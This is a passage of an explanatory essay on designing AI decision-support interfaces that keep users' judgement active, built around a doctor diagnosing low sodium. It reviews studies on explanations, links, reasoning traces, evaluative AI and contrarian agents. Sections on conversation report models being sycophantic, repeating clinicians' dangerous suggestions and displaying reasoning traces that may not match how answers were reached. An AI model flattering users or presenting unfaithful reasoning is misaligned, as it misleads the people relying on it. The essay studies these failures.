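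In the experiment with Theta, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers from 67.2 to 78.2 per cent, and of wrong answers from 78.2 to 82.8 per cent. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to explain why each answer was correct, even when it was wrong. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the justification at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations make people surer of both right and wrong answers when the reasons for each look equally good. They also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question about a wrong answer, from 65 to 28 per cent.

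Some mistakes in an argument are easier to see than others. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, showed each of 800 people one piece of AI-written reasoning about a moral situation and asked whether it contained an error. The researchers had left some of the reasoning intact and, in the rest, had removed a step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. People reported an error in 69.0 per cent of cases with a contradiction and 66.3 per cent with an invented detail, but only 39.4 per cent with a missing step. The last figure overstates how many people noticed the missing step, because 15.5 per cent reported an error even when there was none.

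People who agreed with the conclusion were less likely to report an error. Confident wording ("clearly", "without doubt") also lowered detection, although it didn't make people more likely to agree with the conclusion or trust the system more. Park, Deng and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models and found that missing steps were the most common fault. Models asked to find the errors often overlooked them too. A doctor's line-by-line reading therefore works best on the less common mistakes.

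### Sources and visible contradictions

Links helped more than explanations. With links alone, acceptance of Theta's wrong answers fell from 78.2 to 68.2 per cent, and acceptance of its right answers rose from 67.2 to 73.4 per cent. When an explanation was added to the links, acceptance of wrong answers went back up to 76.9 per cent. Kim and colleagues suggest that a good explanation may make people less likely to look at the sources, and that designers could put the sources first.

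Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one answered correctly 37.0 per cent of the time, compared with 24.2 per cent for those who had links but didn't open any. More careful people may be more likely to click, so the links may account for less of this difference than it suggests. The links were also real, relevant and mostly accurate. A link to a page that doesn't support the claim could make a wrong answer more convincing.

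Contradictions in the explanations also helped people reject wrong answers. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7 per cent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3 per cent of those with consistent ones. The researchers had not introduced the contradictions on purpose, so something else about those three questions may explain part of the gap.

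A product that smooths the contradictions out of a wrong answer without correcting it removes one of the few warnings that people notice. Software could highlight the contradictions instead, but that would not help people notice the missing drip, which contradicts nothing on the page.

### Does displayed reasoning show how the model reached its answer?

Many current models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some products show the trace and others show a summary of it. It is natural to read either as a record of how the model reached its answer. Several people whom Kim and colleagues interviewed read even ordinary step-by-step explanations that way.

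It isn't safe to read a reasoning trace as a record of how the model reached its answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) review research which found that a trace may not match the computation that produced the answer, and that a trace can be wrong when the answer is right, or right when the answer is wrong. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show users a summary of the trace, which is even further removed from the model's computation.

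A trace can still be useful as an argument. If it contains the claim that the thyroid test was normal, the doctor can check the test, whether or not the claim affected the model's answer. But she can't conclude that the model used only the information in the trace, or that the answer is sound because the trace is sensible.

Palod and colleagues also tested how traces affect readers. They gave 125 people with a secondary-school education eight hard problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with answers from the model DeepSeek R1, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. The table shows how the five groups of 25 did.

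| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Reasons for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Reasons for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It was highest, at 47.3 per cent, when people saw only the answer, and between 40.9 and 43.9 per cent in the other groups. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided reasons increase false trust. The full trace made people accept more right answers without changing how many wrong ones they accepted. Reasons in favour were the only display that raised acceptance of wrong answers, by about four points. With 25 people in each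 group, differences of this size could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that no display helped much than that one is best.

Participants' ratings of helpfulness were again a poor guide to how well they judged the answers. They found the reasons in favour helpful 83 per cent of the time and the traces only 56.5 per cent. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 86.7 per cent of the time and judged correctly in 55.8 per cent of cases, compared with 66.7 per cent when they found it unhelpful.

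### Evidence for and against, with no recommendation

| Possible cause | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Diuretic | This type often lowers sodium | The sodium was steady for the first four weeks |
| Drip | It is mostly water, and it started the morning the sodium first fell | The rate is slow, and healthy kidneys would clear the extra water |
| Heart failure | It can lower sodium | No swelling, and the patient's weight is steady |
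| *Add a cause* | | |

> Not yet known: how dilute the urine is. Very dilute urine would count against the diuretic.

Tim Miller, a computer scientist, calls this *evaluative AI*. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he criticises systems that recommend an option and then justify it, and proposes systems that help people test their own hypotheses. The AI supplies evidence for and against each option, and the person decides. On this screen the doctor compares the causes herself, which the AI did for her on the earlier screens, and she can add another cause.

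Designers can attach numbers to the evidence. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool for skin cancer images that uses a measure called the weight of evidence. In its usual form, the weight that a finding *e* gives to a hypothesis *h* is

log [ P(*e* | *h*) / P(*e* | not *h*) ],

which is positive when the finding is more likely if the hypothesis is true. If a fall in sodium on the morning the drip started were four times as likely with the drip to blame as without, the weight would be log 4. The numbers stop a strong point and a feeble one from looking equal. But a reader can add them up, and then the screen contains a recommendation after all.

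Experiments on evaluative AI have had conflicting results. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) reports the most favourable. In that experiment, 450 people were asked to report illegal posts in an imitation social media feed by choosing the right provision of German criminal law and writing down their reasons. One group saw a single suggested provision with a short rationale, another saw arguments for and against several provisions, and a third had no AI. Each person in the AI groups saw one illegal post on which the AI was right and one on which it was wrong.

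When the AI was wrong, people who saw both sides chose the correct provision more often than people who saw a suggestion, and their mistakes were closer to the right answer. People who saw a suggestion were faster when the AI was right. Compared with having no AI, the suggestion did not improve the reasons people wrote and sometimes made them worse. The quality of those reasons matters as much as accuracy for someone who must explain her decision to a colleague.

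Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people want before they say yes. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a given theme was present. The AI was right 70 per cent of the time. To analyse the judgements, they used signal detection theory, which separates how well people can tell two things apart from how readily they say yes. If H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F the share of false themes that the person accepts, and Z the function that turns a share into a position on the normal curve, then

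*d′* = Z(H) − Z(F) and *c* = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)].

Here *d′* measures the ability to tell real themes from false ones, and *c* measures the threshold for saying yes. Someone who accepts 84 per cent of real themes and 16 per cent of false ones has a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. Someone who accepts 93 per cent of real themes and 31 per cent of false ones has the same *d′* but a *c* of −0.5. This second person is equally good at telling them apart but needs less evidence to say yes.

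The groups differed significantly in their thresholds (*c*) but not in accuracy. Compared with people who had no AI, *c* was 0.19 lower for people given a recommendation, 0.34 lower for those given a recommendation with an explanation, and still 0.21 lower for those given a recommendation plus tools for exploring alternatives. It was 0.09 lower for people given the evidence without a recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance. Knowing more about the task didn't prevent the shift.

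The result for the third group should worry designers who want to keep the recommendation and put the evidence underneath. The doctor might explore every row of the table and still need less evidence to blame the diuretic because its name was at the top. But people without AI had set a strict threshold, so a lower one was not necessarily worse. Benk and Miller show that a recommendation changes a person's standard of evidence without the person deciding to change it.

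*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports the least favourable result. The approach did not improve decisions, and people engaged only superficially with the arguments on each side. This is a predictable failure, since a tired doctor can glance at three rows and pick the one she already had in mind. The form also depends on which rows the AI supplies. A model that left the drip out of its reasons could leave it out of the table too. The table would still look complete with three causes in it, and the empty row helps only if the doctor thinks to use it.

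### Questions put to the user

> When did the sodium start to fall, and what changed in the day before that? Which cause do you think is most likely, and which findings fit it poorly? Which test result would change your mind?

This screen is meant to help the doctor lead the reasoning by making her produce a question, a standard of evidence and a view of her own. It contains no answer for her to accept. Its first line might well prompt her to check the nursing notes, where she would find the drip.

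None of the experiments described so far in this section tested a screen like this one. The most similar approach that has been tested is cognitive forcing, which reduced overreliance in the experiment with pictures of meals. Tutoring systems that withhold answers are also similar, but they are designed to teach, while the doctor wants to treat a patient.

Questions can fail in several ways. A doctor who has never managed low sodium can't answer the second question, and asking her more questions won't give her the knowledge she lacks. A question such as "Have you considered the drip?" also implies a recommendation, which she may follow as readily as a direct one. And if the model has good evidence about the cause, withholding it while she works through a form wastes her time and perhaps the patient's.

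A small study of short factual questions suggests that people who already have an answer don't often change it by questioning the AI. Kim and colleagues had 16 people use ChatGPT as they liked, then do the same tasks again with a list of suggested prompts, such as asking why the answer might be wrong. In 44 of 47 cases, they gave the same final answer as before.

### An AI that disagrees

Designers also have to decide whether the AI should side with the user. People may be more open to disagreement than designers assume, as long as the argument starts from something they care about. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people with a questionnaire, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a work presentation. Each dilemma came with replies from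 three AI advisers.

For someone who valued caring for others above achievement, one adviser recommended going to the party because being there shows care. A second also recommended going, but because it would strengthen the person's reputation. A third recommended staying home because caring for a friend also means not overextending oneself. Asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the third kind, which shared their values but opposed their expected decision, 40 per cent of the time. They chose the first kind, which matched both, 31 per cent of the time, and the second, which matched only the decision, 29 per cent of the time.

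This preference for disagreement is mild. Two of the three advisers recommended the decision each participant was expected to prefer, and together they received 60 per cent of the choices, compared with 67 per cent if participants had picked at random. The researchers also inferred these preferences from the questionnaire, so some participants may have favoured the other option.

The preference faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks. The dissenting adviser lost 12.9 percentage points compared with the one that matched both. Participants chose to have no adviser more often as the AI's role grew: 12 per cent of choices when they would consult it, 27 per cent when it would draft a message and 38 per cent when it would act for them. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* measured which adviser people like, not whether they decide better after hearing it.

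Yan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI as Undercover Teammates*, did measure results. In their study 212 people, in 92 groups of three, ranked twelve items by their usefulness after a plane crash in a frozen wilderness. In 28 groups all three members were human. In the other 64, one member was secretly GPT-5, which encouraged agreement in half of these groups and challenged what people said in the other half. Each person ranked the items alone, discussed them in the group for ten minutes and then ranked them alone again. The score added up how many places each item was from its position in an expert ranking, so lower was better.

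| Group | Average error after discussion |
|---|---|
| Three people | 43.2 |
| Two people and a supportive AI | 37.3 |
| Two people and a contrarian AI | 32.5 |

After adjustment for participants' first rankings and how the discussion went, the contrarian groups beat the all-human groups by 9.7 points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. The supportive groups' advantage of 3.9 points fell just short of statistical significance. The amount people talked was similar in all three conditions. People who more often applied a sound principle to the situation improved the most.

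Disagreement may not explain all of the improvement. Before the discussion, the average error was 46.1, and putting the twelve items in random order gives about 48, so the participants knew almost nothing about the task, while GPT-5 probably knew a good deal. In the published example, the contrarian AI objects that the lighter has no fluid and that steel wool and sparks will make a fire, which also gives the group the answer. A supportive AI with the same knowledge had less occasion to mention this. Comparing the two AIs is fairer than comparing them with the all-human groups, but it still can't separate the effect of being challenged from the effect of being told the answer.

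The secrecy also limits what designers can conclude from the result. Fewer than three in ten participants identified the AI. A doctor who knows that an AI was set to disagree with her may find its disagreement easier to ignore.

### Scaffolded friction

Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, want to make disagreement a standard part of the interface. Systems that use several AI agents usually have them resolve their disagreements and deliver one conclusion. Under *scaffolded cognitive friction*, the system would show the disagreements instead. One agent might argue for the diuretic and another, as devil's advocate, for the drip, and the doctor would see the evidence for each and have to decide. The agents would need to be truly different, since similar models tend to make the same mistakes and their debate would not be genuine.

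A single fluent answer makes people feel early on that the matter is closed, so they stop looking. Xu, Shen and colleagues expect visible conflict to interrupt that feeling and keep people looking. But when there is more conflict than a person can hold in mind, they predict "friction shock", in which the person gives up and accepts whatever is easiest. They would therefore reduce this friction for novices and forbid it in trivial searches and emergencies.

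The remedy in this perspective paper is untested, and its predictions are hypotheses for others to examine. Its data come from a count of 1,223 research papers, which measures what researchers write about. The team collected about 8,000 papers from 2023 to March 2026 that a research database lists under both AI and human–computer interaction. A language model compared each title and abstract with three descriptions: making systems efficient and effortless, improving the autonomy of machines, or preserving human agency and critical thinking. The team kept the 1,223 papers that the model assigned to one description with a score of at least 0.7 out of 1, and dropped the other 85 per cent.

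Of the papers kept from early 2026, 67.3 per cent fell under efficiency, 19.6 per cent under machine autonomy and 13.1 per cent under human agency, down from 19.1 per cent in 2025. In a check on 200 papers, the model's labels matched those of human experts 87 per cent of the time. But it correctly labelled only 15 of the 29 papers on machine autonomy and put 12 of the other 14 under efficiency, so the efficiency share is probably too high. The count roughly indicates what abstracts emphasise, but it can't show that effortless interfaces harm judgement or that friction would repair it.

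### What friction costs

The clearest drawback of showing evidence without a recommendation is that decisions take longer. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people shown only evidence took 48.5 seconds per decision, against 28.9 seconds with a plain recommendation, and were no more accurate. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, argue that if a gain in accuracy requires long deliberation or constant monitoring, the design may only have moved the burden onto the user. An extra 20 seconds matters little for one patient whose sodium is falling, but it would add more than two hours to the day of a pharmacist who checks 400 prescriptions.

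People also dislike friction, as their poor ratings of cognitive forcing showed. This is less of a problem when the doctor can choose when to use the slower screen. But people who most need a second look may be especially unlikely to ask for one.

False balance is the more serious worry. A system that must always argue against an answer will do so even when the matter is settled, and two columns of equal length suggest that the evidence is evenly divided. There is a hint of this in the exam problems. Among participants who said they knew the answer immediately, those who saw reasons for and against judged correctly 61.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80.0 per cent for those who saw only the answer. The subgroups were small, but some people plausibly gave up a correct answer after reading a well-written case against it.

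Part of the remedy is to show only disagreement that no model was instructed to produce. If three different models examine the chart separately and all conclude that the drip is the cause, the screen should show that they agree, along with the strongest remaining doubt and how weak it is. If they disagree, the doctor needs to see what they disagree about. An objection from an agent instructed to object doesn't tell her whether there is real disagreement, because the agent would have objected anyway.

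The table below matches each form to the tasks it seems to suit. Most rows are based on one or two experiments, which usually recruited members of the public and showed them far more wrong answers than a current model would give.

| Task | What to show | Grounds | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person can check the answer at once | A bare answer | People who knew the answer judged best with it (Palod and colleagues) | The person skips the check |
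| An emergency, or many similar decisions a day | A plain recommendation, with reasons on request | It is fastest (Benk and Miller) | It lowers the person's standard of evidence |
| A factual question with good published sources | A short answer, with links above any explanation | Links cut acceptance of wrong answers (Kim and colleagues) | Most people don't open them |
| A serious choice between several explanations, with time to think | Evidence for and against each, no recommendation | Better choices when the AI was wrong (Sekwenz and colleagues), though one experiment found no gain | A missing option, or a quick glance |
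| A problem the person half understands | An answer with reasons for and against | The best judgements among people who thought they might solve it (Palod and colleagues) | False balance |
| A group that agrees too quickly | An AI that openly argues the other side | Lower error with a hidden contrarian (Yan and colleagues) | People may ignore it once they know what it is |
| An inquiry whose question is still unsettled | Questions first, evidence afterwards | Judgement only | Leading questions, and novices who can't answer them |

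## Setting how the model behaves in conversation

The doctor can type a reply whichever screen she gets, and the layout has little effect on how the model responds. Suppose the model has ranked the drip above the diuretic, and she replies that it must be the diuretic. A model that accepts every objection will agree, and if she is wrong, her mistake will seem to be backed by a second opinion. But if the model never changes its answer, it will keep ranking the drip first even after she finds evidence against this in the chart. She can then only accept or reject its answer, like the user of Woods's computer consultant. Developers shape this behaviour when they train a model, and hospitals and users shape it further with their instructions, so it needs to be designed separately from the interface.

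*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them, whether or not they are right. OpenAI rolled back an update to ChatGPT in 2025 because of it. Anthropic looked for sycophancy in conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. Two subjects stood out in the results, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Claude was sycophantic in 38 per cent of conversations about spirituality and 25 per cent of those about relationships.

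### What models do when a user disagrees

A model can give way in tone while its answer stays the same. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* separates the two by testing 14 models on 210 questions about health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history. A third of the questions asked for a fact, a third for an explanation and a third for advice. After each answer, the researchers sent a challenge and studied the reply. They used six kinds of challenge, which the doctor might put like this:

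| Challenge | What it disputes | What the doctor might type | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual correction | The truth of a claim | "That isn't when the sodium fell." | Facts |
| Evidence | The grounds for it | "You have no basis for blaming the drip." | All questions |
| Competence | The model's knowledge or ability | "You've misunderstood how kidneys work." | All questions |
| Established knowledge | Its fit with what the field accepts | "Every textbook blames the diuretic." | Explanations and advice |
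| Role | The model's right to advise | "Prescribing is not your business." | Advice |
| Accountability | The harm the advice could do | "My patient could die if I did that." | Advice |

Each challenge came in a mild, a medium and a strong version, which made 2,310 scenarios and 32,340 replies. A language model then labelled every reply in four ways:

| What the label records | What the models did |
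|---|---|
| The original claim | Kept it in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it in 1.5% |
| Authority | Kept it in 75.0%, and otherwise passed it to an outside expert or source, or to the user |
| Manner | Validated the user in 85.1% and openly pushed back in 2.3% |
| Support | Gave reasoning in 55.9% and named a source in 12.0% |

About a third of the replies contained an apology. Models kept the original claim in 58.7 per cent of those, compared with 68.1 per cent of replies without one, so an apology is a weak indicator of whether the answer has changed. Models apologised in 42.4 per cent of replies to stronger challenges and 22.5 per cent of replies to mild ones. If the doctor reads "You're absolutely right, I apologise" above an unchanged ranking, she may well think that the model has rechecked the ranking and confirmed it.

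When users challenged advice, models referred them to someone else in 28.3 per cent of replies, and in 57.3 per cent when the advice was about health. Telling a patient to consult a doctor is often sensible, but it doesn't help a doctor who has asked about a patient's sodium.

The models differed widely, and size did not explain the differences. GPT-5.2 dropped its claim in 0.8 per cent of replies and a small DeepSeek model in 40 per cent. But Claude Haiku 4.5, which the paper counts as a frontier model, kept its claims far less often than average, and a small Qwen model kept them far more often. Models also reacted differently to the same challenge. When the user warned that advice could cause harm, GPT-5.2 kept its claim 24.5 percentage points less often than usual, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept it 19.9 points more often. These differences suggest that training choices matter more than general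 ability.

The labels are more reliable about whether a model kept its claim than about how far it softened it. Two human experts agreed on what happened to the claim in only 69 per cent of replies, and much of their disagreement was about how far the model had revised it. A more important limit is that the challenges came from templates and contained no evidence. About 96 per cent of the first answers to the factual questions were correct, so a good model should nearly always have kept them. The experiment therefore shows how models respond to pressure, but not whether they revise their answers for good reasons.

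### When the user's mistake becomes the model's

The doctor may also put her own view in the chat before the model answers. Models then tend to move towards that view, as the trial with 70 clinicians suggested. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when the view is wrong. The researchers gave models 61 published hospital cases, with or without a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. One version of the list came from experts. For the other, the researchers deleted the correct diagnosis and replaced the next steps with ones an inexperienced doctor might propose, some of them dangerous. The instructions told the models to analyse each case independently and not to mimic the clinician. The team tested eight models in 21 configurations and ran each case 20 times.

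With the expert list, models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone, partly because they could copy it from the list. With the flawed list, they included it 5.4 points less often on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and almost zero for Gemini 3 Pro.

Models also repeated the dangerous suggestions. Of those that clinicians had graded as potentially fatal, GPT-4o repeated 77.8 per cent at least once in 20 runs, and GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting repeated 25.9 per cent. Lopez and colleagues point out that users can't see this kind of copying, unlike open agreement.

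Three changes to the prompt were tested on GPT-5 without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. One told the model that the user was an inexperienced clinician. Another added a statement beginning "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input, and the third combined the two. The flawed list had lowered GPT-5's score by 10.4 points, and each of the three prompts reversed the drop. The other two models had lost about three points each and also recovered. None of the prompts reduced the benefit of the expert list.

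The prompts were less effective at reducing the worst advice. The table gives the share of harmful suggestions that models repeated in more than half of their runs, averaged over the three models.

| Possible harm | Ordinary prompt | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 23.2% | 2.8% |
| Moderate | 24.2% | 1.2% |
| Severe | 7.7% | 0.5% |
| Death | 3.7% | 2.9% |

With one of the prompts, GPT-5 repeated more of the potentially fatal suggestions at least once, 51.9 per cent instead of 40.7. The percentages fit a total of 27 such suggestions, so the increase is three suggestions and may be chance. Another remedy was to run the model 20 times and keep only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs. Across all 21 configurations, this cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that were repeated from 32.1 to 5.3 per cent and kept 73.1 per cent of the helpful steps from the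 expert list.

The doctor can easily type that she isn't confident whenever that is true. Software that adds the sentence to every message would misrepresent her whenever she is confident. It might also lead the model to discount her objections when she has good reason to object. Nobody has tested this, because Lopez and colleagues used the prompts only on the opening lists.

The researchers did test arguments separately, with ordinary prompts. They took runs in which the correct diagnosis was on the model's list and asked the model to choose one diagnosis. If it chose wrongly, they sent a clinician's argument for the correct diagnosis. If it chose correctly, they argued for a plausible wrong one.

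| Model | Switched when the clinician was right | Switched when the clinician was wrong | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 |
| Qwen3 80B, no reasoning | 93.5% | 74.6% | 18.9 |
| GPT-5, no reasoning | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 26.3% | 6.2% | 20.1 |
| Qwen3 80B, with reasoning | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 |

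An ideal partner would score 100 per cent in the first column and zero in the second. The first two models switched almost every time, so the doctor can learn nothing from their agreement. Lopez and colleagues call such models "conformist" and use "dogmatic" for models that resist almost every argument, such as Qwen3 with reasoning.

Reasoning made GPT-5 much less likely to follow a clinician who was wrong, but also stopped it from following most of those who were right. In signal detection terms, its *d′* went from about 1.2 to 0.9 while its threshold for switching rose steeply, so it changed its answer less readily but got no better at telling good arguments from bad ones. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different runs, and the cases a model still gets wrong after reasoning are probably hard ones. Newer models may do better.

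The effect of giving reasons differed between models. GPT-5 without reasoning abandoned a correct diagnosis 45.7 per cent of the time when the clinician argued for a wrong one, and 16.5 per cent when the clinician merely asserted it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave way more often to bare assertions (73.9 per cent) than to arguments (42.9 per cent). Lopez and colleagues suggest that it may have treated a bare assertion as an authoritative clinical judgement. They advise clinicians to get a conformist model's answer before sharing their own, and to treat a dogmatic model as a separate second opinion that isn't worth arguing with.

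### What developers ask for

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it did so because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves".

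The first and fourth values can conflict. The doctor asks for the cause and wants it quickly, but she might judge the case better if the model gave her the evidence and let her work it out. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the relevant passage, which warns against a model that follows instructions only literally or optimises for immediate approval. It also warns against one that privately decides what someone "really" wants, because that risks paternalism. The model should consider how the user might respond to relevant information or to a chance to think, and raise the point when appropriate. OpenAI's example is an angry email that the sender might regret. But the model must not treat its prediction of the user's eventual decision as a decision already made.

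In the doctor's case, the model should therefore give her the cause she asked for and add that the dates don't fit the diuretic well. It should not withhold the answer because it predicts that she would later be glad to have worked the case out herself. But her hospital could build its own tool that asks for her view first, because the Model Spec lets developers direct their own applications within OpenAI's limits, and lets users direct the model within the developers' limits.

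Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. He also regrets that OpenAI removed the instruction to be curious, which it classed as style guidance. This is a loss for an inquiry, since a curious model might have asked the doctor when the sodium began to fall.

Anthropic's equivalent document is a constitution for Claude. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action, and thinks the gap has widened. The hospital can check whether the model followed a rule, for example whether a reply mentioned the dates. Good character should carry over to situations the rule-writers didn't foresee, but the hospital will find it harder to predict what the model will do when a doctor objects. Both approaches still require a decision about how to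 weigh a user's present request against her later judgement.

Models may not always behave as their developers ask. Researchers scored earlier models on how well they supported human agency and found low to moderate support overall. Claude models scored highest overall but lowest on leaving users' values alone. Only one model, a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, consistently asked clarifying questions.

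*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* raises a deeper objection to relying on intent. It argues that over many interactions with a very capable AI, a person can lose real power to affect the world while still feeling in control. If so, the doctor could approve of every reply while relying more and more on earlier replies to judge it, much as Gutoreva and colleagues feared. The argument is theoretical and concerns AI more capable than people, but it shows why a user's approval can't be the only test of whether a model supports her judgement.

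### What a model needs in order to support an inquiry

*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, by researchers at Google, proposes three requirements that don't depend on the user's approval. The first is *competence*, the ability to assess evidence as well as recall facts. A competent model distinguishes established fact from inference, opinion and speculation. In the doctor's case, it is a fact that the sodium fell on the morning the drip started, and an inference that the drip caused the fall.

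The second is *falsifiability*, which means the model must state its conclusions in a form that someone could prove wrong. On request, it should give the evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting findings and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. Those conditions are Lumbroso's falsifier. The paper accepts that a model's account of how it reached its answer may be inaccurate, as with reasoning traces.

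The third is *epistemic virtue*: truthfulness, honesty about what one doesn't know, and readiness to revise beliefs to be more accurate. The paper judges virtue by behaviour and takes no position on what goes on inside the model. These requirements depend on each other. GPT-4o was very ready to revise its beliefs, but it couldn't tell which arguments justified a revision.

A model that met all three could still do the doctor's thinking for her, so the paper adds that AI should scaffold people's reasoning instead of replacing it. For example, a model might ask a student what they think of the structure of their notes before offering to turn them into an essay, provided the student wants that. The paper acknowledges that users may find this kind of help irrelevant or pedantic, which is a problem for developers who train models on users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues (2024), cited in *How AI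 Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, traced sycophancy partly to biases in such ratings.

*Epistemic Agency in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), from the University of Toronto, calls this role the *Knowledge-Building Partner*, an AI system that supports inquiry without claiming epistemic authority. The AI finds patterns and develops hypotheses, while the person keeps reflective control. The paper bases this division on the view that a language model's output is not knowledge, because it lacks reflective regulation, resistance to revision and commitment to norms.

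The experiments by Lopez and colleagues complicate the second of those reasons. GPT-5 with reasoning resisted most arguments, including most of the correct ones, so it was not resisting for good reasons. But a partner that claims no authority also shouldn't drop its view whenever someone objects. The four labels in the disagreement study help here because they separate the claim from the authority. A model can maintain that the drip is to blame and still leave the decision to the doctor.

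### The same objection, made badly and then well

Suppose the model has told the doctor that the drip is the most likely cause, because of the dates. She replies that it's obviously the diuretic, since these drugs lower sodium all the time. A good reply would be:

> I still think the drip is more likely. Diuretics of this type do often lower sodium, which is why this one is second on the list. But that doesn't explain why sodium held steady for four weeks and then fell on the morning the drip started. A dose change just before the fall or a low sodium result from before the drip would change my view. Does the chart show either?

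The reply opens by stating that the answer has not changed, with no apology to suggest otherwise. It acknowledges the true part of her objection, explains why that isn't enough, and describes the kind of evidence that would be. It also includes a question that directs her back to the chart, where she can find something the model doesn't have.

She looks, and discovers that a colleague doubled the dose of the diuretic the evening before the sodium fell. She now makes the same objection with a reason behind it. If the model can read the drug chart, it should confirm the dose there. Then it might reply:

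> That changes my answer. I had assumed the dose stayed the same. Both the higher dose and the drip came within a day of the fall, so the timing no longer makes the drip the more likely cause. I now think the two are about equally likely, and they may be acting together. Very dilute urine would make the diuretic less likely.

A conformist model would have agreed with the doctor about the diuretic at her first message, and a dogmatic one would have found a reason to keep ranking the drip first after her second. The good reply changes the assessment only as far as the new fact justifies, and it identifies the assumption that failed, so the doctor knows what else to recheck. She argued for the same conclusion both times, and the replies differ because she gave different grounds. A test that records only whether a model keeps or switches its answer could easily miss this, since the second reply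 does neither. The doctor might stop both the drug and the drip while she waits for the urine result. Whatever she decides, she can explain it to the colleague who asks next week, including the part she discovered herself.

### Is it paternalistic to withhold an answer?

Neither of those replies withholds anything, but some of the designs in earlier sections do, by asking for the doctor's view first or by showing evidence without a recommendation. The doctor is a qualified adult who asked a plain question. If the model has a good answer but gives her an exercise instead because it will be good for her, that is paternalism, and she is entitled to resent it.

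The objection is much weaker if the user chose the arrangement herself. If she knows that she skims when she is tired, and so sets the model to ask for her view before it answers, she is using it to carry out her own decision. She should be able to cancel the setting as easily as she made it.

A hospital that requires the same step of all its doctors needs a different defence, which is that the step protects patients. For the same reason, nobody thinks it insults the nurse when two people check a bag of blood before a transfusion. The hospital still has to show that the step catches enough mistakes to be worth the time.

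Benk and Miller found that a recommendation lowered people's standard of evidence without their choosing it, so a direct answer may also interfere with her judgement. That is a good reason to warn her about the effect, but not to refuse the recommendation, because she asked for it and can allow for an influence she knows about.

Where nobody has chosen a setting, the model can tell her that it has a likely cause and ask whether she wants to hear it now or after she has written down her own. It should never pretend to have no view, which would be dishonest and would teach her to distrust it. Most people will probably ask for the answer straight away, as they did in Marcoccia's experiments when advice was available on request. A person working on her own question, with nobody else at risk, is free to make that choice even if she judges less well as a result.

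## Keeping the skill that leading depends on

Taking the model's answer straight away may do the doctor more harm in five years than it does today. Her best safeguard so far has been to write down the likely causes before she reads the answer. That works because she has treated many patients with low sodium and knows what usually lowers it. A trainee who has always had an AI's answer to such cases could follow the same procedure and write down nothing useful. The doctor may also get worse at listing causes if she relies on the model, because she would practise neither producing answers nor judging them, and both take much the same knowledge. The procedure would look the same in the hospital's records but catch fewer mistakes.

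Warnings about "deskilling" often fail to distinguish three effects. A trainee may never learn the skill. An experienced doctor may lose a skill she had. Or she may keep the skill but use it less carefully while an AI is available, and recover once the AI is gone.

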